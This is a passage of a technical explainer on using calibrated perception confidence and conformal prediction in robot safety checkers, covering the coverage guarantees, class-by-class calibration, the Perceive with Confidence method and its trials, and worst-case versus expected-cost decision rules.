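# Checking robot safety with calibrated perception confidence

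## Confidence scores, calibration and conformal prediction

A robot that works near people usually has a safety checker, a component that approves, changes or blocks each planned action according to safety rules and a description of the scene. The rules can be exact, such as staying 4 m from people and 0.5 m from trees. The description comes from a perception model, nearly always a neural network that reads camera or lidar data, which can make mistakes. Engineers can reduce the harm from these mistakes by having the model output every answer it has not ruled out, instead of one best guess, and by building this set so that it contains the truth at a known rate. The usual tool for building such sets is conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed around the turn of the century and that works with the output of any model.

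### From the sensor to the safety checker

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, describe a typical chain from sensing to planning. A depth camera measures distances along a set of rays. A segmentation network assigns a category, such as tree or car, to whatever each ray hits. A mapping algorithm merges these measurements into a grid and stores a probability for each category in every cell. A planner then looks for a path that keeps the required distance from each category (in their example, 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars), and a safety checker, if the system has one, tests the path against the same map. They point out that the planning layer in most such systems treats the map as ground truth.

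A checker at the end of this chain has no information about the world except what the earlier steps pass to it. Suppose the perception model labels a person as a tree and passes on only that top label. The checker applies the tree rule, computes that the path stays 0.6 m away, and approves it. Every step after the mislabelling is correct. *GARV* (2026), an algorithm that checks a robot's high-level plan against a safety monitor on a graph of the scene, returns a "model-relative" certificate. This certificate holds for the graph, and it holds for the real room only as far as the graph matches the room.

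An experiment with a simulated robot arm illustrates how much can depend on that match. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a filter that represents the gripper and the obstacles as ellipsoids and changes the arm's commands as little as possible while keeping the ellipsoids apart. One version took the obstacle's ellipsoid from the simulator's true data at the start of each episode and never updated it. On one suite of tasks, with a stationary obstacle close to the target, this version cut the share of episodes with a collision from 95% to 9%. When the obstacles moved during the episode, the same filter had collisions in 90.5% of episodes, against 90% with no filter. The filter also lost its benefit on two of the other three suites, while on the third it still cut collisions from 84.5% to 62%. A version that located every object again at each step had collisions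 in 30.5% of episodes on the first suite.

Label errors have had worse consequences on the road. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. For the next five seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. When it labelled her an unknown object, it predicted that she would stand still. After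 each switch, it also treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software could not label an object "pedestrian" unless the object was near a crosswalk.

A second perception system can catch some errors of the first, though it can also be wrong. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes such an independent check for robots whose networks map images straight to motor commands, because in those robots a perception error immediately becomes unsafe motion. If the detector misses an object altogether, there is no label to doubt and nothing to attach a set of possible labels to. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats missed objects as a central threat to downstream control. Sundarsingh and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee, which covers wrong labels on things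 that the sensor has measured, and assume that the sensor measures everything in range.

### What a confidence score measures

A perception network that classifies objects typically ends by converting its raw outputs into a positive number for each label, with the numbers adding up to one. An object might get 0.80 for tree, 0.12 for person and 0.08 for free space. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but training only raises the number for the correct label on the training images. It does not ensure that 80% of new objects that get 0.80 for "tree" are trees.

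A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors that work outside the setting they were trained for, gives the example that predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, so a detector that is calibrated on city streets at noon may be badly overconfident in fog. The survey adds that the error can differ by class, object size and region of the image.

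Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured some of these differences in open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text query names. Such a detector's score reflects how similar an image region is to the query. With the query wording fixed, the detector GroundingDINO gave small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels in area) a mean score of 0.18 and large ones (at least 96 × 96) a mean of 0.52, and two other detectors showed the same trend. They suggest that this happens because a small region has fewer pixels to average over, which makes its feature vector noisier and moves it further from the query's vector. Changing a specific query such as "a dog" to "an object" also lowered the mean score on identical image regions, from 0.403 to 0.194.

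In practice, a fixed cut-off of 0.3 discards small objects that the detector has located correctly but given scores of 0.08 or 0.11. For a mobile robot, these could include a distant person.

The effect of prompt wording can be even less predictable than that. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) searched field photographs for cowpea flowers. One detector's average precision was close to zero with the prompt "a flower" and 0.35 with "a closed bud".

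Studies usually found older networks overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the current generation tends to be underconfident on familiar data. Soon and Hsieh likewise found scores below the true success rate for objects of every size, with the largest gap for small ones. A designer therefore cannot correct confidence scores by assuming that networks are always overconfident.

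Engineers can correct a model's confidence scores using labelled cases that it was not trained on. They group predictions by score and replace each score with the frequency of correct answers in its group, or fit a smooth correction curve. It is hard to tell how well the correction has worked. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define perfect calibration for a yes-or-no question as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where f(X) is the model's score for input X, and Y is 1 when the answer is yes. The common measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is the average distance between the two sides of this equation. People estimate it by sorting the scores into bins, but the estimate can be near zero when the real error is 0.5. The textbook's example is a model whose scores are all very close to 0.5, although the outcome for each score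 is certain, with half of the outcomes yes and half no.

A perfectly calibrated model can still give almost no information about individual objects. If 3% of objects are people, a model that outputs "person 0.03" for every object is perfectly calibrated, but a checker could not use its scores to tell people from other objects.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction ranks candidate answers by their scores, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. It uses labelled examples to determine how far down the ranking to go to include the correct answer. Split conformal prediction, the version most used in robotics, works as follows.

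1. Train the model, then freeze it.
2. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
3. For each of them, compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. A common choice for labels is 1 − p(true label): if the object was a tree and the model gave "tree" 0.70, the score is 0.30.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
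5. For a new object, keep every label whose own score, 1 − p(label), is at most q. The labels that remain form the prediction set.

The calibration cases have to be new to the model because a network fits its training images too well. Scores on those images would be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and α is 0.1. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, since ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. If that score is 0.90, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.10. The robot then meets an object to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.80 for tree, 0.12 for person and 0.08 for free space.

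| Label | Model's probability | Score, 1 − p | In the set? | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.80 | 0.20 | yes | 0.5 m |
| Person | 0.12 | 0.88 | yes | 4 m |
| Free space | 0.08 | 0.92 | no | none |

The prediction set is {tree, person}. A path 1 m from the object breaks the rule for people, so a checker that receives the set can reject the path, while one that receives only the top label would approve it. If the model had output tree 0.95, person 0.04 and free space 0.01, the set would have been the singleton {tree}, and the robot would have treated the label as certain.

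Nine of the imaginary model's 99 calibration cases had scores above the threshold of 0.90, so the model gave the true label a probability under 0.10 in those cases. A better model would have had a lower threshold and smaller sets.

Other kinds of answer need other scores. Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, put margins around the boxes that a detector draws in driving scenes. Their simplest score is the distance between the predicted and true position of each of the four box coordinates, and they allow each coordinate an error rate of α/4 so that the error rate for the whole box stays within α. Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments*, build sets for what a road user is, where it is and what it is doing, and require the three sets to be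 consistent. The choice of score affects the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee, as the proof shows.

### Why the guarantee holds

Conformal prediction guarantees that coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, is at least 1 − α. The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

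Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new object's true label. Nobody can compute Sₙ₊₁ while the robot is running, because the true label is unknown, but the proof depends only on its rank. For simplicity, assume that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among the n + 1 scores. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so that q is the k-th smallest calibration score. Then Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α. Step 5 keeps the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so it keeps the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

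Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1), and in the example it is exactly 90/100. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model has the same coverage as a good one but produces larger prediction sets. If n is so small that k exceeds n, there is no k-th score, so the threshold becomes infinite and every label stays in the set. With α = 0.1, this happens when there are fewer than nine cases.

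Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Randomly shuffling a set of labelled images, then using 99 for calibration and one for testing, satisfies it. But it is easy to violate. For example, 99 successive video frames of one tree resemble each other far more than they resemble the next object on the path. A robot's planner also changes what the camera sees by choosing where to drive, which is called closed-loop distribution shift. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) explains that an attacker who alters the input image breaks the assumption outright.

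### What the 90% averages over

The proof treats both the new object and the 99 calibration cases as random draws. Its guarantee, called marginal coverage, is therefore an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, although they collect only one and use it for months.

The long-run coverage from a fixed calibration set depends on which cases the set contains. If the cases are independent draws from a single population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability, and the scores have no ties, this coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided that these are whole numbers. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk in 2012. In the tree-or-person example, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About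 46% of calibration sets would give the robot less than 90% coverage, and about 6% would give it less than 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage.

In the correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the engineer picks δ, the tolerated chance that the calibration set gives coverage below 1 − α, and runs the same procedure with a stricter error rate α′. This α′ is chosen so that the Beta distribution with parameters (1−α′)(n+1) and α′(n+1) puts probability δ below 1 − α. With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, and the chance that coverage falls short of 90% drops from 46% to about 2.5%. The 94th score would leave that chance at 6%, just above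 δ. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same distribution from ranks alone and bases a small-sample correction on it. More data also helps. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage is a little under 0.01. This dataset-conditional guarantee seems the more sensible one for a safety checker, since the robot has to use the calibration set it has and the correction raises the threshold only slightly.

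Neither guarantee applies to the particular object in front of the robot. The set {tree, person} does not mean that this object is 90% likely to be a tree or a person. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no useful method has 90% coverage for every possible input. When inputs vary continuously, as camera images in effect do, such a method would have to include each candidate answer, however absurd, at least 90% of the time. Because no exact image occurs twice, a finite dataset cannot rule out that a particular image is an exception to the pattern of all the others, so the method would have to allow for every conceivable exception.

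### Rare classes and class-by-class calibration

Coverage for each class is achievable, unlike coverage for each input, but ordinary split conformal prediction does not guarantee it. For example, if 3% of the objects a robot meets are people, the prediction sets could leave out "person" every time a person is there and contain the right label for 92.8% of everything else. Overall coverage would be 0.97 × 0.928, or about 90%, so a 90% coverage guarantee would still hold.

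Calibration would not reveal this problem. The 99 calibration cases would include about three people. If the model gave all three almost no probability, their scores would be among the nine above the threshold, where their exact values make no difference. Such a model is plausible. When Soon and Hsieh repeated their measurements on a dataset with 1,203 categories, the link between small size and low confidence scores was strongest for rare categories.

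Calibrating each class separately fixes this. The engineer sorts the calibration cases by true label and computes a separate threshold for people, trees and free space. For a new object, the prediction set includes "person" if that label's score is at most the threshold for people, and likewise for the other labels. The same proof applies within each class, because a new person is exchangeable with the people in the calibration set. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α within each class.

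In the running example, suppose the model is weak on people and the 90th smallest of 99 scores for people is 0.97. "Person" then stays in the set whenever its probability is at least 0.03. The object with tree 0.95 and person 0.04, which previously got {tree}, now gets {tree, person}, so a cautious robot will keep well away from many real trees. When the model is good, class-by-class calibration can add little extra caution. When Ries and colleagues calibrated the margins around boxes class by class, coverage improved on three driving datasets and the margins hardly widened.

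The method would also have exposed the fault in the Uber software, given the right calibration data. A system that cannot output "pedestrian" away from a crosswalk gives that label a probability of zero for anyone there, and hence a score of 1. If more than about a tenth of the calibration pedestrians were away from crosswalks, the threshold for that class would rise to 1 and every prediction set would include "pedestrian". Engineers would see before the car was driven that these sets were nearly useless for driving.

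Calibrating each class separately takes a lot of data. Each class needs roughly 1/α labelled examples of its own, because with fewer its threshold excludes nothing and the label stays in every prediction set. At α = 0.1 the minimum is nine people, and if 3% of objects are people, finding nine takes about 300 labelled objects. With only nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and its coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A threshold for people as steady as the one in the original example requires 99 people, or about 3,300 labelled objects. At α = 0.01, the minimum itself rises to 99 people.

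Coverage among people in general also does not imply coverage among distant people or people at dusk. The same construction works for any groups the engineer fixes in advance, whether by label, by input features such as measured distance, or by both, but each group needs its own calibration cases. If half of the people a robot meets are more than 20 m away, getting even the minimum of nine distant people requires labelling about 600 objects.

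## Calibrating a detector for every viewpoint in a run

A robot takes many images as it crosses a room, and missing an obstacle in just one of them can cause a collision. A guarantee about single images is therefore too weak. Suppose a detector outputs prediction sets, which are the regions of floor that obstacles may occupy, with 95% coverage on each image. If errors on different images are independent, the probability that these regions contain the obstacles in all 30 images of a short run is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

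In practice the errors are not independent. A detector that misses a chair in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because the view has hardly changed. Per-image coverage of 95% doesn't determine the share of runs without an error. That share could be as high as 95% if the errors cluster in a few bad runs, or zero if they are spread evenly, since 5% of 30 images is an average of 1.5 errors per run.

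The same problem arises within an image that shows several objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) distinguishes object-level guarantees, which hold for a chosen share of all objects, from image-level guarantees, which hold for every object in a chosen share of images. If each image has five objects and errors are independent, 90% coverage of objects means that every object's region is right in only 59% of images.

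An engineer can extend a guarantee for single images to a whole run with a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the chances of each. For 90% coverage over 30 images, each image gets an error rate of 10%/30, or 0.33%. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a navigation method for a robot that balances on a ball, offers this correction for its predictions of where obstacles will move, but it makes the margins larger. At an error rate of 0.33%, a finite threshold also requires at least 299 calibration images, and each should come from a separate run to keep them exchangeable. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, add that the bounds keep widening as runs get longer, until they are too conservative for planning.

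Treating the whole run as one calibration case avoids dividing the error rate across its viewpoints. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) scores each recorded run by its largest estimation error at any sampled moment, then applies split conformal prediction to those scores. Because each run contributes only one score, errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. A 90% guarantee for whole runs needs at least nine calibration runs instead of 299.

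The drawback is that the worst moment of a run sets the margin for every other moment. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the vehicle's possible states into regions and calibrating a bound for each. They reason that perception errors often depend on the state: a camera may blur only at high speed, and a lidar may pick up stray reflections only at some angles. On a standard hill-climbing car problem and a one-tenth-scale racing car, their bounds gave much tighter predictions of where the vehicle could end up than time-varying bounds did.

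### Closed-loop distribution shift

Whole-run calibration assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, but the calibration itself can break this assumption. Suppose engineers record runs with an uncalibrated detector and find that its boxes need an extra 0.3 m on each side. With the wider boxes, the robot swings further out around each chair and sees the next one from an angle absent from the recordings, where the detector may do worse. The new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

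Recording new runs with the wider boxes gives a new margin, which changes the paths again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. It arises for robots that plan around their own uncertainty. Geng and colleagues avoid it because their controller is fixed and never uses the bounds, which engineers use only in a proof before deployment.

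*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) removes the circularity by making the calibration independent of the path. Its method, PwC, estimates how wrong the detector can be from any viewpoint in a room, including those the robot never visits. An extended version with the same title (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) gives the details and adds a second type of perception model and faster trials.

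### How Perceive with Confidence works

In PwC, each calibration case is a whole room and its contents. The engineers need the true outlines of the obstacles in each room. They also fix a finite set S of robot states, each a position and a velocity, from which the planner will later build its paths.

The detector processes the camera's view from every state in S and outputs boxes on the floor plan. The engineers then move every side of every box outward by the same distance q, and look for the smallest q at which the boxes together enclose all the obstacles visible from that state. The room's nonconformity score is the smallest q that works for all states at once:

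U = min { q : O(s) ⊆ B(s, q) for every s in S }

Here O(s) is the floor area of the obstacles visible from state s, and B(s, q) is the area inside the detector's boxes from s after widening by q. If the boxes must be widened by 0.1 m from most viewpoints in a room but by 0.6 m from one corner, the room's score is 0.6 m.

The threshold q̂ comes from split conformal prediction with the Beta correction, allowing a 1% chance that the calibration set gives too little coverage. For 400 rooms and α = 0.15, the correction moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th.

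In a new room, the robot widens every box by q̂. With probability at least 1 − α, the room's score is no larger than q̂, and in that case the widened boxes enclose every visible obstacle from every state in S. Neither this guarantee nor any room's score depends on the robot's path, so the planner can respond to the wider boxes in any way, and its designers can change it later.

Boxes that extend 0.75 m too far on every side would soon block a cluttered room, so PwC combines views. As the robot moves, a filter keeps an area marked as occupied only if it was inside the boxes in every view so far. The filter adds the areas it removes to the known free space. Suppose a chair stands between 3.0 m and 3.6 m along a wall. From one viewpoint its widened box runs from 2.6 m to 4.5 m, and from the next it runs from 2.1 m to 3.9 m. The overlap runs from 2.6 m to 3.9 m, which is smaller than either box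 and still contains the chair. Areas behind furniture or outside the camera's view stay unknown, and the planner may not route the robot through them.

This filter would be dangerous with per-image coverage. It never changes a spot from free back to occupied, so one view that misses a chair removes the chair for the rest of the run, and each further view would be another chance to make that mistake. PwC can intersect views safely because its guarantee applies to all viewpoints in the room together.

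Bounding the collision rate also requires a planner that is safe whenever its map is correct. Such a planner keeps the robot inside known free space and rejects any action that would make a later collision unavoidable, such as speeding up when the robot is too close to the edge of that space to stop in time. If the widened boxes enclose the obstacles from every state, the known free space never contains an obstacle, so the robot hits nothing. Collisions are therefore possible only in rooms whose score exceeds q̂, which are at most a fraction α of all rooms.

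The guarantee therefore averages over rooms, so a robot that spends a year in one room does not get a new 85% chance of safety each day. Every run there is safe if the room's score is below q̂, but if the score is above q̂, the same blind spot could cause repeated collisions.

### When the detector misses an object

PwC can widen only the boxes it keeps. It always keeps the detector's 15 most likely boxes, however low their scores, so low confidence alone rarely removes a chair from the map.

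Sometimes none of the 15 boxes lies near the chair. During calibration, the room's score is then the distance by which boxes elsewhere would have to grow to enclose the chair, which could be several metres. If more than 43 of the 400 calibration rooms had such a viewpoint, q̂ would be that large and the robot would find hardly any free space. Otherwise, q̂ would stay moderate and these rooms would fall within the tolerated error. In a new room with the same fault, the robot could mark the chair's place as free and walk into it. PwC limits how often this happens across rooms, but it cannot detect a miss when it occurs.

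Unlike much of the work on conformal object detection, PwC counts missed objects. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), methods that calibrate only the boxes matched to a real object ignore missed objects. Other methods either calibrate the confidence cut-off or widen the boxes that pass it until they also cover the missed objects. Widening fails on images with no detections, and in a study of railway signals this prevented two of three pretrained detectors from meeting the target.

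### Results in simulation

Mei and colleagues simulated 8 m × 8 m rooms with one to five chairs, taken from a large collection of furniture models. A four-legged robot had to reach a goal about 7 m away, using a camera with a 70° field of view and 3DETR, an existing neural network that detects objects in 3D data. They calibrated on 400 rooms and tested on 100 others. The number of states sampled per room is 400 in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix. With a target of 85%, the margin q̂ was 0.75 m.

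Two baselines used the same planner, one with 3DETR's boxes unchanged and the other with a version of 3DETR fine-tuned on 100 more rooms. A third baseline, CP-avg, also used conformal prediction but bounded the error rate averaged over viewpoints, whereas PwC uses the worst viewpoint. CP-avg's margin was only 0.05 m.

PwC had no collisions in the 100 test rooms and reached the goal in 90% of them, slightly less often than the baselines. Fine-tuning the detector before calibrating it cut the margin to 0.65 m, again without collisions. The researchers also counted misdetections, runs in which the map at any time showed part of an obstacle as free space. At every value of α they tested, PwC kept the misdetection rate below the tolerated rate and CP-avg exceeded it.

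The gap in collisions was much smaller than the gap in misdetections. In one comparison at the 85% target, CP-avg avoided collisions in 99% of rooms and PwC in all of them. A few randomly placed chairs are often out of the robot's way, so it can get past them even with a wrong map. When Mei and colleagues put a single chair directly between the start and the goal, both CP-avg and the unmodified 3DETR fell short of 85% safety, while PwC met the target.

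Another robot widened each box according to the detector's own confidence, adding more room around less certain boxes. It reached the goal in 97% of rooms and collided in 3%, but its map was wrong at some point in 67%, compared with 7% for PwC, so raw confidence was a poor guide to how much margin a box needed.

The paper tests closed-loop distribution shift directly by raising the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal from 1 to 10. The robot's states moved further from the sample used in calibration. Misdetections rose from 54% to 64% of rooms with CP-avg and from zero to 2% with PwC, but collisions with CP-avg fell from 14% to 2%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small planner change can degrade perception, but not the paper's further claim that the shift raises collision rates.

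Data used to improve the detector can't also be used to calibrate it. When the researchers split 400 rooms evenly between the two purposes, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of test rooms. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the goal rate fell to 76%. This is probably because, with only 100 calibration rooms, the Beta correction uses the 94th smallest score, which is close to the worst room's score.

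The boxes also add caution because their sides always run parallel to the walls, so they fit badly around a chair that stands at an angle. With randomly rotated chairs, the margin rose to 1.10 m and the widened boxes could leave the robot stuck. Mei and colleagues replaced the detector with NU-MCC, a network that estimates how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. Calibration then sets the distance below which a point counts as occupied, and a larger distance enlarges the occupied area, just as a larger margin enlarges the boxes. The robot reached the goal 46% more often than with boxes, still without collisions.

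### Trials with a real robot

For the physical trials, the researchers arranged four to eight chairs, all new to the detector, in 30 layouts and ran both PwC and CP-avg in each. The robot, a Unitree Go1, walked at about 0.4 m/s. The safety margins, calculated in simulation, were 0.73 m for PwC and 0.02 m for CP-avg. The researchers relied on depth measurements, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Some passages between chairs were about 1.8 m wide, which left only 0.4 m of free space with PwC's margin.

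PwC was safe in 27 of its 30 trials (90%), above its 85% target. CP-avg had a misdetection in every trial and collided with a chair in half of them. With only 30 trials, PwC's result is compatible with a true safety rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The difference between the two methods is much clearer, since PwC had three collisions and CP-avg had fifteen.

In a second set of trials, the robot walked at 1.5 m/s through 15 new layouts. PwC collided in 20% of them and reached the goal in 53.3%, while CP-avg collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%. PwC's collision rate was above the tolerated 15%, but it represents three collisions, and a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would have three or more in 15 trials about 40% of the time.

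For the fast trials, the researchers also assumed that the calibration would still hold if they kept the sampled positions and scaled up the velocities. This is true only if the detector works equally well at any speed, and the blurring that Geng and colleagues mention would prevent that.

### What the guarantee assumes

The score takes the worst case over the sampled states only, so the proof does not cover an image taken between two of them. Likewise, "any safe planner" means any planner that builds its paths from that sample. Using fewer states reduces the work of calibration but makes planning harder. The robot reached the goal in 47% of rooms with 1,050 states, compared with 90% with 2,000.

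The proof also assumes the robot's position is known. In the trials, the camera's motion tracking supplied it. If the tracking drifts, correct boxes end up in the wrong place on the map, and q̂ does not account for this error. Sensor noise is easier to include because engineers can treat it as part of the room and sample it during calibration, although noise that changes over time is harder to handle this way.

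The guarantee holds only if new rooms come from the same population as the calibration rooms, so a margin calibrated on chairs does not cover glass tables or trailing cables. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployment rarely matches the data used to build a system, citing pedestrians and drivers, whose behaviour varies with traffic, visibility and social norms. PwC removes the shift caused by the robot's own planner, but not shifts in the environment.

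Finally, the obstacles must not move. The filter never marks cleared floor as occupied again, so a person who stepped onto it would be missing from the map no matter how wide the margin is. People also react to the robot, so a new path changes the scene as well as the robot's view of it. Checking every viewpoint in a fixed scene is then no longer enough.

Methods for moving surroundings therefore return to the circular problem and try to control it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) starts with a planner that has no margin, calibrates a margin, and recalibrates it as the other agents respond, aiming for one that no longer changes the data it was calibrated on. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* treats each change of planner as a bounded disturbance and sets the next margin to the current calibrated one plus an allowance for how far the change could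 shift other agents' behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance when several agents update their margins. These methods calibrate predictions of how others will move, so a robot among people would still need a detector to find them.

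## Acting on the most dangerous possibility in the set

A robot that receives the prediction set {tree, person} still has to decide how close to drive. Most methods use the pessimistic rule of acting as if the most dangerous member of the set were the true one. PwC applies this rule to positions. An obstacle could be anywhere inside a widened box, so the robot stays out of the whole box.

If a robot takes only actions that would be safe whichever member of the set were true, it can act unsafely only when the set misses the truth, which happens with probability at most α. This holds however the robot chooses among the actions that meet this condition, so the planner can take the fastest one. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of images, at least 95% of single decisions are safe. The same guarantee holds for whole runs if the sets contain the truth throughout 95% of them.

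A wrong set does not always cause harm. If the object is a tree and the set is {person}, the robot keeps 4 m away from a tree. Harm occurs only if the actual object requires more caution than any member of the set and the robot comes close enough for the difference to matter. Failure rates can therefore be well below α.

The most dangerous member of the set may depend on the robot's action. Required distances don't conflict, because a robot that stays 4 m from an object in case it is a person also meets the 0.5 m requirement for a tree. But steering choices can conflict if, for example, a vehicle could be at either the left or the right edge of a road, since turning left is dangerous in one case and turning right in the other. The robot must then test every action against every member, and sometimes no action is safe for all of them.

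### Worst case or expected cost

A robot could instead weigh each possibility by its probability and take the action with the lowest expected cost. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out which kind of decision-maker should prefer which rule. Their risk-averse agent wants a floor under its results. For each input x it takes an action a(x) and names a utility ν(x) such that

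P[ u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ] ≥ 1 − α

Here u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the truth is y. The agent aims to maximize the average floor.

If the agent knows only the prediction set and its coverage, it should follow the pessimistic rule and take the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set. If α is below 0.5, no other rule guarantees a higher average floor across all the populations for which the coverage holds.

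Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent need not lose anything by acting on sets, even though reducing a model's output to a set discards the probabilities. Let a*(x) and ν*(x) be the actions and floors of the best possible policy, designed with full knowledge of the population, and let C*(x) contain every answer y for which u(a*(x), y) ≥ ν*(x). The floor holds with probability at least 1 − α, so C*(x) contains the true answer at least that often. The action a*(x) yields at least ν*(x) for every member of C*(x), so the pessimistic rule applied to this set secures a floor at least as high.

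These ideal sets depend on the agent's utilities. Ordinary split conformal prediction provides the same coverage but ignores how harmful each error would be, so its sets often give a lower floor on utility. The paper's method, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), approximates the ideal sets from a model's probabilities and then calibrates a single number to restore the coverage guarantee.

The researchers compared the rules on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four possible actions. The table gives each action's utility under two of the conditions, its worst case, and its expected utility if the patient has a 20% chance of having COVID-19 and an 80% chance of being healthy.

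| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

For the set {healthy, COVID-19}, the pessimistic rule orders more tests. The expected-utility rule takes no action, and would take none until the probability of COVID-19 passed 43%. In the experiment, the expected-utility rule with a calibrated model had the highest average utility, but it took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC, with α = 0.02, took no action in fewer than 10% of COVID-19 cases and lost less than 5% of the average utility.

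Part of this gap comes from the table of utilities, which gives a missed case of COVID-19 a score of 0, only 10 points below the best outcome. If the score were −100, the expected-utility rule would order tests once the probability of COVID-19 passed about 5%. An expected-utility rule can be as cautious as its designer likes, if the utilities reflect how bad the worst outcomes are.

The expected-cost rule can be more cautious than the pessimistic rule, which ignores everything outside the set. The earlier object with probabilities of 0.95 for tree, 0.04 for person and 0.01 for free space had the prediction set {tree}, so the pessimistic rule lets the robot pass at 0.5 m. If a detour costs 1 and driving too close to a person costs 1,000, passing has an expected cost of 40, so the robot should take the detour. The expected-cost rule is better if the designer can state the costs and trust the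 probabilities, particularly when the robot makes many decisions and only the total cost matters.

The detour is worthwhile if the true probability of a person is 0.04 but not if it is 0.0004, and few perception models estimate such small probabilities accurately. The pessimistic rule requires only coverage, meaning that the set contains the true possibility at a chosen rate, and conformal prediction provides this even with a bad model.

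### A map with several labels per cell

Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the rule to the labels in a robot's map. Their simulated environments measure 70 m by 25 m and contain a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The robot must reach a goal while staying at least 4 m from the person, 2 m from the truck, 1 m from the car and 0.5 m from the trees. Its map stores label probabilities for cells 1 m wide.

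Each calibration case is a whole environment with known labels. Its nonconformity score is the worst error that the mapping algorithm makes anywhere in it:

s = max over paths, times and cells of [ 1 − p(true label of the cell) ]

If the map ever assigns only a 0.05 probability of "person" to a cell that contains a person, the score for that environment is at least 0.95, however good the rest of the map is. As in PwC, taking the worst case keeps the calibration valid on any route.

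Testing every path is impossible, so the researchers drove 10 random paths in each of 50 environments. They then set the threshold q with the Beta correction, allowing a 10% chance that the calibration set would give too little coverage. For a 95% target, the corrected threshold is the largest of the 50 scores, so a single environment determines how cautious the robot is everywhere.

In a new environment, the robot repeats the following steps until it reaches the goal.

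1. Measure the surroundings and update the probabilities in the map.
2. For each measured cell, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.
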